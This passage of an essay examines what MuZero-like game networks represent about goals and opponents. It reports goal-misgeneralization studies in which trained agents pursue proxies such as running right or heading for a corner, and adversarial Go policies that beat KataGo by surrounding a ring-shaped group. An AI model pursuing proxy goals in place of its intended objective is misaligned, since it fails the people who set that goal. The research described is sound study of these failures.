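Two rows of five look much the same on a board, so a model that only counted rows could not easily identify the winner. The steady value in that example suggests that the hidden state retains the result once the game is decided.

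This does not show that the model recognises the winning row. A Gomoku position is often lost several moves before the end, when one player has two threats and the other can block only one. The value may therefore have been close to its limit before the row was completed, and the model may change extreme values slowly. One could test this by having White complete five in a row just before Black does, in an otherwise identical game. If the model registers which side won first, its value should then favour White.

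A similar test would work in chess. After rook to h4 gives checkmate, the tester could apply an illegal Black move that captures the rook. If the value still showed a win for White, the model would have represented the game as over. If the value moved towards Black, the model would still be evaluating the pieces as though play could continue.

### Why a value-driven player need not hurry

MuZero does not discount later results in board games, so a checkmate now and a certain checkmate ten moves later are both worth 1. A perfect value function therefore gives no reason to choose the quicker one. The program may face the same choice on the next turn and postpone the win again. Only the rules on repetition and on 50 turns without progress eventually force it to act.

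Schrittwieser and colleagues used a discount of 0.997 for Atari. In chess, that discount would make mate ten moves later worth 0.997¹⁰, or about 0.97, so the program would choose the immediate mate. But a discount also changes the objective. A certain win after 100 moves would be worth only 0.74, so the program would give it up for a gamble that wins at once with a probability of 88% and otherwise loses at once, because the gamble is worth 0.88 − 0.12 = 0.76.

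Even without a discount, the program's mistakes give it some reason to win quickly. Suppose it has a one in 1,000 chance each turn of turning a win into a draw. A win that needs five more turns is then worth about 0.995, and one that needs 50 is worth about 0.951. MuZero learns values from its own games, so its value estimates can reflect this difference. As the program improves, the difference shrinks, and small errors in the estimates can easily hide it.

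AlphaZero's search has another slight advantage here. It scores a checkmate as exactly +1, whereas the network might give 0.98 to a winning position where the game continues. MuZero's search uses a predicted value for both, so it may not score the checkmate clearly higher.

### Aimless play in won positions

Leela has failed to win games because of this kind of indifference. In 2018 its developers gave it partial access to endgame tablebases, which list the exact result of every position with only a few pieces. Directly after a capture or a pawn move, Leela could look up whether the position was won, but not how to win it. *Tablebase support and Leela weirdness in endgame* (crem, 2018) reports that with seven pieces left and a 99% chance of winning, Leela might give away material to reach a six-piece position that the tablebase listed as won, because the search ranked 100% above 99%. Leela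 then had to win the new position without the tablebase's help, and it often drew or lost.

A user in the forum discussion *Leela endgame training* also complained that Leela played a basic queen ending "in a completely aimless manner", taking as long as possible to win with only three pieces on the board. This is weak evidence about the network because the engine had tablebase access, which the user suspected was faulty.

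Leela Chess Zero's *Lc0 v0.25 has been released* (2020) announced a new output that predicts how many moves remain in the game. The developers hoped it would lead the search to shorter wins and reduce "shuffling", or moving pieces back and forth without progress. The search can use it to reward shorter games when Leela is ahead and longer ones when it is behind. Haque (2021) notes that AlphaZero had no such output. According to brianr, in *Lc0 Game Length*, the new output reduces the "trolling" that Leela was known for in endgames but does not appear to make it stronger, which would mean that most of the delay in winning was harmless.

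A chess network without search shows the same problem more clearly. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) trained networks to predict Stockfish's estimate of the winning chances after each legal move. The program plays the move with the highest prediction. When Stockfish finds a forced mate, it reports the number of turns to mate, but the researchers converted all of these numbers to 100%. They also divided the percentages into 128 bins, so everything above about 99.2% fell into the top bin.

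In a game against a human rated 2145, one of these networks could force checkmate on its third turn. It chose a different knight check that led to mate on the fifth. The network has no memory of its earlier moves, so it might switch to another winning plan on the next turn. Ruoss and colleagues report that it sometimes drew or even lost games from such winning positions. Their largest network solved 95.4% of 10,000 puzzles, so it could generally find winning moves.

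Their remedy used Stockfish, a separate engine. When the network's five best moves all scored above 99% and Stockfish's evaluation agreed, the program played whichever of the five Stockfish ranked highest. The largest network was rated 2895 against humans on Lichess but only 2299 against other programs. Ruoss and colleagues suggest one reason for the gap may be that humans resign lost positions, whereas programs make their opponent finish the game.

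A program that takes a longer route to a win may still have the goal of winning, since a person who cares only about the result might do the same. When programs failed to win winning positions, the fault was in the values. Stockfish's 100% was correct for Stockfish, which would have gone on to give mate, and the tablebase's 100% was correct for a perfect player, but neither was correct for the program that had to play the position. MuZero should be less prone to this error because its values come from its own results. If it regularly failed to win a type of position, the value it gives such positions would fall during training.

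### Proxy goals in other trained agents

A program rewarded for winning may also have learned to pursue something that usually goes with winning, such as extra material or an exposed enemy king in chess. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, demonstrated this kind of error in simpler games by changing the games after training so that the real goal no longer coincided with what had usually gone with it.

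In CoinRun, an agent crosses a level full of obstacles to reach a coin. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers moved it, the agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. Another agent learned to find cheese that was always in the top right corner of a maze, and it later went to that corner even when the cheese was somewhere else. A third agent was rewarded for opening chests with single-use keys, and it trained with fewer keys than chests. When keys were plentiful, it tended to collect them all before opening the remaining chests, although the extra keys had no use.

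*CoinRun* (2023) repeated the experiment, and the standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels. An agent that ignored the coin would still have run into it in 55.50%. The small difference may come from the trained agent's greater skill at staying alive, so its success rate is little evidence that it was seeking the coin.

Langosco and colleagues also found that the CoinRun agent's policy, which chooses actions, and its value function had learned different proxies, with the policy learning to move right and the value function learning to associate reward with a location. MuZero's policy and value could diverge in the same way. Something similar happens in Leela, where the policy fails to select checkmates that the value output rates correctly.

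Chess gives a network more chances than CoinRun did to unlearn a proxy for the goal. In the original CoinRun training, the coin was always at the end of the level. In chess, a player who grabs material at the wrong moment loses, and the value target records the loss. Even a few cases that separate the proxy from the goal can help a lot. When 2% of the CoinRun training levels had a randomly placed coin, the agent pursued the coin much more reliably.

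The remaining risk is in rare positions. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves that training for the best average score can leave a proxy in place if the situations that expose it are rare enough. Suppose a proxy turns a win (+1) into a loss (−1) in one chess game out of 10,000. The average score falls by only 0.0002, so training could easily fail to correct the proxy. The paper instead proposes training to reduce the largest shortfall in any situation, and proves that this objective resists proxies. In the chess example, that shortfall is the full 2 points. MuZero trains for the average score over its own games. Both players in those games use the same network, so they may rarely reach the positions where a shared proxy would fail.

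### Finding and moving a goal inside a network

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, looked inside one of the cheese-seeking agents. During training, the cheese had been somewhere in a five-by-five area in the top right corner. In about 5,000 new mazes, they examined the square where the agent chose between the path to the cheese and the path to the corner. Predictions based on three measures of distance were right 82.4% of the time, while always guessing that the agent would reach the cheese was right 71.4% of the time. The agent was more likely to go for the cheese when it was close in a straight line, even after the researchers allowed for path length. It therefore seems to have two goals, and its surroundings influence which one it follows.

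About halfway through the network, the researchers found 11 channels, or grids of internal numbers, whose values follow the position of the cheese. They replaced these values with the ones from another maze. The agent's most likely move changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place.

They could also direct the agent by hand. Raising just one of the 32,768 numbers at that stage of the network often made the agent walk towards the matching part of the maze and ignore the real cheese. But some locations were hard to target, especially those far from the route to the top right corner. Editing all 11 channels worked slightly better than editing one, but moving the actual cheese worked better than either, so the network must have other ways of tracking the cheese.

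Mini and colleagues call this a goal representation that researchers can retarget. A more cautious reading is that they changed where the agent locates the cheese, but not its tendency to seek it. The chess equivalent would be to make the network locate the enemy king on another square. MuZero might then attack that square, but it would still be playing for checkmate.

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to connect a language model's goal with a map and a plan. They gave OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B a text picture of a grid with walls and asked it to reach a goal square. They trained probes to recover the grid from the model's internal numbers. A nonlinear probe identified the contents of about 70–75% of the squares, whereas a linear one identified 39% on 11 by 11 grids. The recovered maps were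 blurred, but they placed the goal less than two steps from its true position on average, even on the largest grids.

On average, 82.5% of the model's actions were the best ones on the map that the probe recovered from it. Of the actions that were wrong on the real grid, 57.9% were right on the recovered map, which suggests that many errors came from a poor map rather than a failure to pursue the goal. However, the actions matched the real grid better overall than they matched the recovered map, so the probe had missed some of what the model used.

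Another probe recovered short plans. Just before the model acted, the probe predicted the first step correctly 66% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. Before the model began its written reasoning, a probe recovered the first five steps exactly in 7.3% of cases, compared with 0.1% by chance.

The model could also be distracted. When the grid contained a key but no door, it picked up the useless key in 17% of attempts, and 75% of its wrong steps led towards the key. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned from its training text that keys mean progress in games.

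In the study, patching changed the model's behaviour only when it was applied to every layer at once, so the link between the map, the plan and the action remains uncertain. The study is also an imperfect guide to MuZero. The language model receives its goal as an input and has to store it, whereas MuZero always plays for the same result and never has to distinguish that goal from another.

### The swap test

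Changing MuZero's goal after training would directly test how far its knowledge depends on that goal. The tester would leave the network unchanged, set the search to optimize for a different result, and see whether MuZero could plan for it.

Losing on purpose seems the simplest alternative, but it is too easy against an opponent who wants to win. It becomes difficult if the opponent also tries to lose, as in chess problems called selfmates, where White forces an unwilling Black to give checkmate. White usually needs a large advantage, because Black must have no other legal move left.

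Reversing MuZero's values would be a poor way to solve selfmates. The values forecast what happens when both players try to win, so a search for low values would throw away the pieces White needs to force Black's moves. A fairer test would use selfmates only a few moves long and evaluate only the positions at the end of each line. It would also give all legal moves equal probability instead of using the policy, which would steer the search towards ordinary good play.

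The correct line ends in an unusual position, with White checkmated despite having far more pieces than Black. If the predicted value there is close to a loss for White, it reflects the checkmate and not just the piece count. The tester could then repeat the search with the rule program supplying the real boards. If this search succeeded where the one using the learned model failed, the fault would be in the dynamics function. If both failed, the network could not recognise the mate even on a correct board.

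The descriptions of MuZero's model lead to different predictions:

| What MuZero has learned | Expected result on short selfmates |
|---|---|
| A complete simulator of chess | The learned model does about as well as the rule program |
| A model that keeps what matters for strong play | It succeeds when the line resembles normal chess and fails when the position depends on something it has left out |
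| A model that is accurate only for familiar play | It makes many errors, because strong players almost never make these moves |
| Mostly habits of good play | It fails once the policy no longer guides the search |

Success would show that MuZero can use its knowledge of chess for another purpose, but not that the network contains a replaceable goal, because the new goal would be in the search program, as the old one was.

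Neither Schrittwieser and colleagues nor Guei and colleagues report a test of this kind. Leela's developers have tried a milder change of goal, which Leela Chess Zero's *The Lc0 v0.30.0 WDL rescale/contempt implementation* (2023) describes. From March 2020, users could tell the search to seek or avoid draws. With separate probabilities for the three results, the search can calculate

score = chance of winning + *d* × chance of drawing − chance of losing

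where *d* is the worth of a draw. Ordinary chess uses *d* = 0. For White in an Armageddon game, where a draw counts as a win for Black, *d* is −1.

Suppose a solid move gives White a 30% chance of winning, 65% of drawing and 5% of losing, while a risky move gives 45%, 20% and 35%. In ordinary chess the solid move scores 0.25 and the risky one 0.10. In Armageddon they score −0.40 and −0.10, so the search switches to the risky move without any retraining. MuZero could not make the same switch, because its value output combines the three chances into one number.

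The developers found that the setting had little effect on Leela's choice of openings, and that White's winning chances against a strong modern engine were too slim for good Armageddon play. They also did a separate training run with only Armageddon games. An ordinary network's probabilities still describe games in which both players value a draw normally, so they become less accurate when the goal changes.

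Version 0.30 added an adjustment for the difference in strength between the players, which also leaves the policy unchanged. The developers therefore advise users to let the search examine at least 10,000 positions. With fewer, the moves that the policy learned for ordinary chess influence the result too much.

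## What the system represents about its opponent

MuZero's search has to predict the opponent's replies, which depend on the opponent's goal. In chess, the opponent wants the opposite result. A program could learn this about its opponent, or a programmer could supply it with a minus sign. MuZero's code shows that it relies mostly on the minus sign.

### The same network on both sides

ipsec, in *MuZero pseudocode*, reproduces the outline code for the program. Each training game loads the latest network once and uses it to choose every move, for White and Black alike. No older version, human player or other engine ever takes the other side. MuZero's training opponent therefore improves exactly as fast as MuZero does and shares all its preferences and blind spots.

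The random choice of early moves and the noise at the root of the search make this opponent less predictable. The program chooses randomly for the first 30 moves of a game, then always plays the most visited move. The noise has a weight of 25% and is added only at the root, not deeper in the tree, where the imagined replies come from.

MuZero's search chooses moves for both sides using the same formula and the same policy. After White's imagined knight move to g6, the prediction function *f* gives a probability for each of Black's replies. It learned these probabilities from searches that MuZero ran when playing Black. MuZero therefore predicts its opponent's reply by predicting what it would do itself in that position.

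### One change of sign

Schrittwieser and colleagues' search equations average the values along a line without changing their sign, which suits a game with one player. Their pseudocode adds the sign change needed for two players. When a simulation reaches a new position with value *v*, the program works back to the root, adding *v* at every position where the same player is to move and −*v* at every position where the other player is.

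*Pseudocode for Stochastic MuZero* (Mononofu, 2022) has the same line in its code for games with chance. According to a comment there, the two players alternate turns in backgammon, while the same player always moves in the number puzzle 2048. For each game, a programmer writes a short function that specifies whose turn it is, so the same search can handle 2048 as a single-player puzzle and backgammon as a contest between two players.

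The MuZero pseudocode does not specify which player's chances a value describes. If it describes the chances of the player to move, as in AlphaZero, then the value stored after White's move describes Black's chances, and White should pick the move with the lowest value. The pseudocode picks the highest, which is correct only if the value describes the chances of the player who has just moved. The function that prepares the training targets receives the player as an input but never uses it, so it does not show which convention is intended. A working program has to use one convention throughout, because mixing the two would make each side choose the moves that most help its opponent.

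A small example shows how much depends on the sign. White can capture a pawn or make a quiet move, and Black can answer either one by retreating or counterattacking:

| White's move | Black's reply | Value for White | Value for Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capture | Retreat | +0.6 | −0.6 |
| Capture | Counterattack | −0.8 | +0.8 |
| Quiet move | Retreat | +0.2 | −0.2 |
| Quiet move | Counterattack | +0.1 | −0.1 |

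With the sign change, the search favours the counterattack on Black's turn after the capture. If eight of ten simulations follow the counterattack and two follow the retreat, the capture is worth 0.8 × (−0.8) + 0.2 × 0.6 = −0.52 to White. The quiet move is worth between 0.1 and 0.2 however Black replies, so White plays it.

Without the sign change, the search would choose Black's replies for White's benefit. If it chose a retreat eight times and a counterattack twice, the capture would be worth 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × (−0.8) = 0.32, and White would play it, relying on Black to retreat.

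The average of −0.52 still overrates the capture, which is worth −0.8 against the best reply. Schrittwieser and colleagues note that with unlimited simulations this kind of search converges to the minimax value, the result when both sides play perfectly. In a shorter search, the weaker replies still affect the average, and the policy influences how much.

### What the programmers wrote and what the network learned

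The programmers wrote the search program to assume that the players alternate, that one side's gain is the other's loss, and that each side picks what is good for itself. The opponent's goal is therefore programmed in. The network learned which replies are likely, such as a pawn taking a knight, and how good the resulting positions are.

Through training, the network picks up some of the opposition between the players. In a game that someone wins, the value target switches between +1 and −1 with every move, so *f* needs information about whose turn it is. If the hidden state encoded every piece correctly but the wrong side to move, a value that should be 0.9 could come out close to −0.9. The policy is also trained on searches that selected Black's moves for Black's benefit. With the search switched off, the network would still predict replies that hurt White, although it need not contain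 any description of Black's goal.

A variant of the selfmate test could show how far the network's predictions of where Black's moves lead depend on Black having its usual aim. The tester would use helpmates, chess problems in which Black cooperates with White to get checkmated, and remove the sign change from the search. If the search found the helpmates, that would show that the network can predict where Black's moves lead even when Black makes them for an unusual purpose.

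### "Mine" and "yours"

A network that plays both sides can record a piece by its colour or by whether it belongs to the side to move. Linear probes could recover the board from Othello-GPT only after researchers labelled the discs "mine" and "yours" instead of black and white. Karvonen adopted this labelling for Chess-GPT and trained one set of 64 probes on White's turns and another on Black's.

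The labels matter because a linear probe can only add weighted numbers, not multiply them. Suppose that one internal number, *m*, is +1 when the piece on g6 belongs to the side to move and −1 when it belongs to the other side. A second number, *t*, is +1 on White's turns and −1 on Black's. The piece is white when *m* and *t* are equal (*m* × *t* = +1) and black when they differ (*m* × *t* = −1). Any weighted sum of *m* and *t* averages zero over the two cases with a white piece and over the two with a black one, so the probe cannot separate the colours, even though the network has all the information about colour.

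This coding is efficient because the rules are almost the same for both players. A network that records whether each piece belongs to the player to move or to the opponent can learn just once how a knight attacks an enemy rook, and use this on both White's and Black's turns.

In *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (2024), Karvonen, Wright and colleagues found the same kind of coding without training a probe for it. They used sparse autoencoders, which break a network's internal numbers into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. This method needs no labels for pieces or players. One feature in the chess network detects a knight on f3 that belongs to the player to move. When such a feature is active, what it detects is present more than 95% of the time.

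Jenner and colleagues explain that Leela's input marks each piece as the player's or the opponent's and rotates the board so that the side to move is always at the same end. The network therefore does not have to learn to tell the two sides apart. The MuZero networks that Guei and colleagues trained for Go and Gomoku also receive the two players' stones in separate grids, and other grids show whose turn it is.

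MuZero receives this help only at the root of its search. The players swap roles after each imagined move, but MuZero gets no new board showing the change, so the dynamics function has to exchange "mine" and "yours" throughout the hidden state or track the turn in another way. A tester could find out which it does by training both kinds of probe on hidden states after one, two and three imagined moves.

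A network could use a perfect record of which pieces belong to each player to find the legal moves and still be unable to predict which of those moves the opponent will choose.

### The opponent's next move

MuZero's training requires it to predict the opponent's choices, because the five moves of each unroll alternate between the two sides. Guei and colleagues found that in 9×9 Go and Gomoku, the errors in the hidden states, policies and values rose and fell from one move to the next, and were larger for the second player's moves. They do not explain why.

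The second player is whichever side did not start the game, and in half of MuZero's games that is MuZero itself, so this result is not evidence of a poorer model of the opponent. A test of how well MuZero models its opponent would sort the errors by whether each imagined move belongs to the searching side or the other side. If only the starting order mattered, the errors would not differ between the two groups once each side had started equally often.

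In the studies of look-ahead in Leela, patching the square of the opponent's reply had surprisingly little effect. Jenner and colleagues suggest two possible reasons. The reply may be too obvious to need much computation, since they kept only puzzles in which a much weaker network also gave it a high probability. Or suppressing the opponent's best reply may not make the first move look any worse.

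The second reason reflects a limit of the experiment, which was poorly suited to finding a representation of the opponent's reply. It counted something as important if patching it lowered the probability of the right move. If patching removes the network's information about Black's best defence to a White sacrifice, the sacrifice looks at least as good as before, so its probability does not fall. In most of the puzzles, the reply also lands on the same square as the first move, though the reply's square was no more important in the puzzles where it does not.

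Cruz found the same in longer puzzles. When the second or fourth move had a square that it shared with no other move, patching that square had no significant direct effect. But probes suggested that the network held information about these moves, which it may use in a way that patching one square at a time does not reveal.

A better experiment would start with a tempting move that only one reply refutes. If the network rejects the move because it has found that reply, patching the reply's square should make the network more likely to choose the move. The work on overridden checkmates showed that Leela's network registers the opponent's threats, so this experiment would have a reasonable chance of success.

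### Opponents as individuals

None of this evidence is about differences between opponents. Chess-GPT learned to predict the moves of human players, who make different mistakes at different levels, so distinguishing between levels could help its predictions. Karvonen trained a probe on the network to tell whether the player with the white pieces had a rating below 1550 or above 2050, using positions from the middle of the game. It was right 90.5% of the time, compared with 69.3% for a probe on a network with random weights. Predicting the rating itself worked less well, with an average error of 150 points, compared with 215 for the random network.

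The network also uses this estimate of skill. Karvonen took the network's average activations in 2,000 games by strong players, subtracted the average from 2,000 games by weak players, and added the difference to its activations while it played against Stockfish's weakest setting. In games that began with 20 random moves, its win rate rose from 16.7% to 43.2%. The skill probe had classified 99.4% of such games as played by weak players, so the network had apparently been imitating weak play. In ordinary games, adding the difference raised the win rate only from 69.6% to 72.3%, but subtracting it lowered the win rate to 11.9%.

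Chess-GPT may not represent each player's skill separately. The probe estimated only White's rating, and chess sites usually pair players of similar strength, so the probe may have detected the overall level of play. Separate probes for White and Black, tested on games between a strong player and a weak one, would show whether the network represents the two skill levels separately.

The Maia networks predict what a human of a given rating would play. Maia-3's input includes the rating, encoded as a mixture of two learned lists of 128 numbers each, one for weak play and one for strong. The weak list makes up 86% of the mixture for a rating of 700 and 50% for a rating of 2500.

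Litman switched off each of the network's 128 attention heads in turn to measure how far a higher rating shifts computation to deeper layers. For each type of move, he averaged the layers of the heads that mattered, giving more weight to those with larger effects. From a rating of 700 to one of 2500, this average moved 0.88 layers deeper for knight moves that attack the king and queen at once, and between 0.52 and 0.55 layers deeper for the same attack by a pawn, bishop or rook.

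Maia-3 seems to represent a stronger player by adding specialised calculations to a shared base, rather than by switching to a separate network for each level. For knight forks, one early head contributed about the same amount at every rating, while the contributions of two later heads grew four- to eightfold and made up 30% of the total effect at 2500. Greater confidence in good moves does not explain the shift to deeper layers, because the heads behind blunders also shifted deeper, by 0.21 to 0.32 layers, even though blunders became less likely as the rating rose.

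MuZero has nothing comparable. Its input includes the last 100 positions, which could show that an opponent has been blundering. But both sides had the same strength in every training game, so training did not reward the network for estimating the opponent's skill.

This affects which moves MuZero prefers. Suppose a solid move is worth 0.30 whatever the reply, while a trap is worth −0.20 if the opponent finds the right answer and 0.90 otherwise. If MuZero's search follows the right answer in 95% of simulations, the trap is worth 0.95 × (−0.20) + 0.05 × 0.90 ≈ −0.15, and MuZero plays the solid move. Against a beginner who finds the answer only 20% of the time, the trap is worth 0.68. A search that took the opponent's replies from a network like Maia could set the trap. MuZero would still play the solid move, because its search treats the beginner's replies as if MuZero were choosing them.

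### Opponents that play unlike the program

Missing a trap against a beginner does little harm, because MuZero will probably win anyway. An opponent that plays strangely on purpose is more dangerous. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained programs to beat KataGo, an open-source Go engine. KataGo learned largely from self-play and uses a network and search much like AlphaZero's. These programs won more than 97% of their games against KataGo running at superhuman settings.

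Ordinary amateurs can beat the attackers at Go. The attackers' most effective method is to let KataGo build a ring-shaped group of stones and then surround it. KataGo treats the group as safe until it is too late to save it. Human experts learned the method and beat strong Go programs with it.

Unlike KataGo, the attackers had a model of their particular opponent. On KataGo's turns, the attackers' search took moves from KataGo's own policy network. KataGo's search filled in the attacker's replies with moves that KataGo itself would have played.

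A wrong judgement of the position explains the defeats better than that mistaken expectation does. Like MuZero, KataGo begins each turn from the real board, so if it fails to expect a strange move, its next search can still take that move into account. Yet KataGo continued to rate its position as winning while the ring closed around its stones, when the earlier strange moves were already on the board. Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) found a related weakness in *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?* When they added one or two pointless moves to Go positions, strong programs made errors that a beginner could recognise. These errors did not require a clever opponent to keep playing.

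The two explanations are still connected through training. Two copies of the same program rarely build and attack these rings, so the network gets few chances to learn how they turn out. Training against a narrow range of opponents leaves the value estimate wrong in positions that only a different kind of player would create.

Adding such positions to training has helped only partly. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three KataGo networks: one trained on hand-made examples of the attack, one trained against a series of new attackers, and one with a transformer in place of the usual design. The defences stopped some of the known attacks, but newly trained attackers still won 91% of their games against the first network, 81% against the second and 78% against the third, mostly with new versions of the ring. The networks had learned to handle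 particular attacks but not a general rule about surrounded groups.

MuZero also trains only against itself, so it probably has similar gaps in its judgement, although these studies did not test it and chess has no direct equivalent of the ring. It may also be vulnerable in a way that KataGo is not, because KataGo's search uses exact rules, while MuZero's uses a learned dynamics function that may be inaccurate after strange moves. Guei and colleagues propose using decoded boards to find hidden states that MuZero handles badly, then designing attacks around them.

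A tester could separate the possible faults by checking MuZero's value estimate after each surprising move. If the estimate becomes accurate once the move is on the real board, the fault was in the expected reply or in the dynamics function. The tester could then find out which by repeating the earlier search with the rule program supplying the imagined boards. If the estimate is still wrong on the real board, the fault is in MuZero's evaluation of the position.

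### Why chess is the easy case

A chess program needs to know very little about its opponent. The two sides have almost the same pieces and options, so one network can choose moves for both. Their interests are exactly opposed, so one value estimate works for both if its sign is reversed. Perfect play is also safe against any opponent. If White can guarantee a draw against the best replies, White will do at least as well against weaker ones. Real programs are not perfect, as the attacks on KataGo show, but a program that aims for the best play against the best replies does not need to know which opponent it faces.

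The sign change stops working when the players' aims are not opposed. Suppose that in the last round of a tournament White needs to win, while a draw is as good as a win for Black. White scores a win as +1 and anything else as −1, and Black scores the reverse. Their aims are still opposed, so the search needs only a new value. Now suppose that a draw would also earn White a prize, so both players score it as +1. Changing the sign of White's value would give Black −1 for a draw, and the search would select moves for Black that avoid a draw, even though both players want one. The program would need to learn a separate value for each player from games with these rewards, and use each player's own value to choose that player's moves.

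In games with hidden information, a player needs a model of the opponent even when their interests are opposed. Schrittwieser and colleagues state that MuZero does not directly address games such as poker. A poker player has to infer the opponent's cards from the opponent's actions, which requires knowing something about how that opponent plays. Suppose half of an opponent's hands are strong and the opponent always bets with them. If the opponent also bets with a third of the weak hands, the probability that a bet comes from a strong hand is 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × ⅓) = 75%. If the opponent never bluffs, it is 100%. The right response to the same bet, with the same cards, may therefore depend on how often the opponent bluffs.

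Training against the latest version of the same program can also fail in such games. In rock-paper-scissors, a program that learns to beat its current self moves from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock. An opponent can exploit any one of these policies, but not their average, which plays each move a third of the time. Mononofu's code for Leduc poker, a very small version of poker, therefore adds a second network that learns the program's average policy over the course of training. The program plays from this average part of the time and otherwise uses the usual search to look for the best response.
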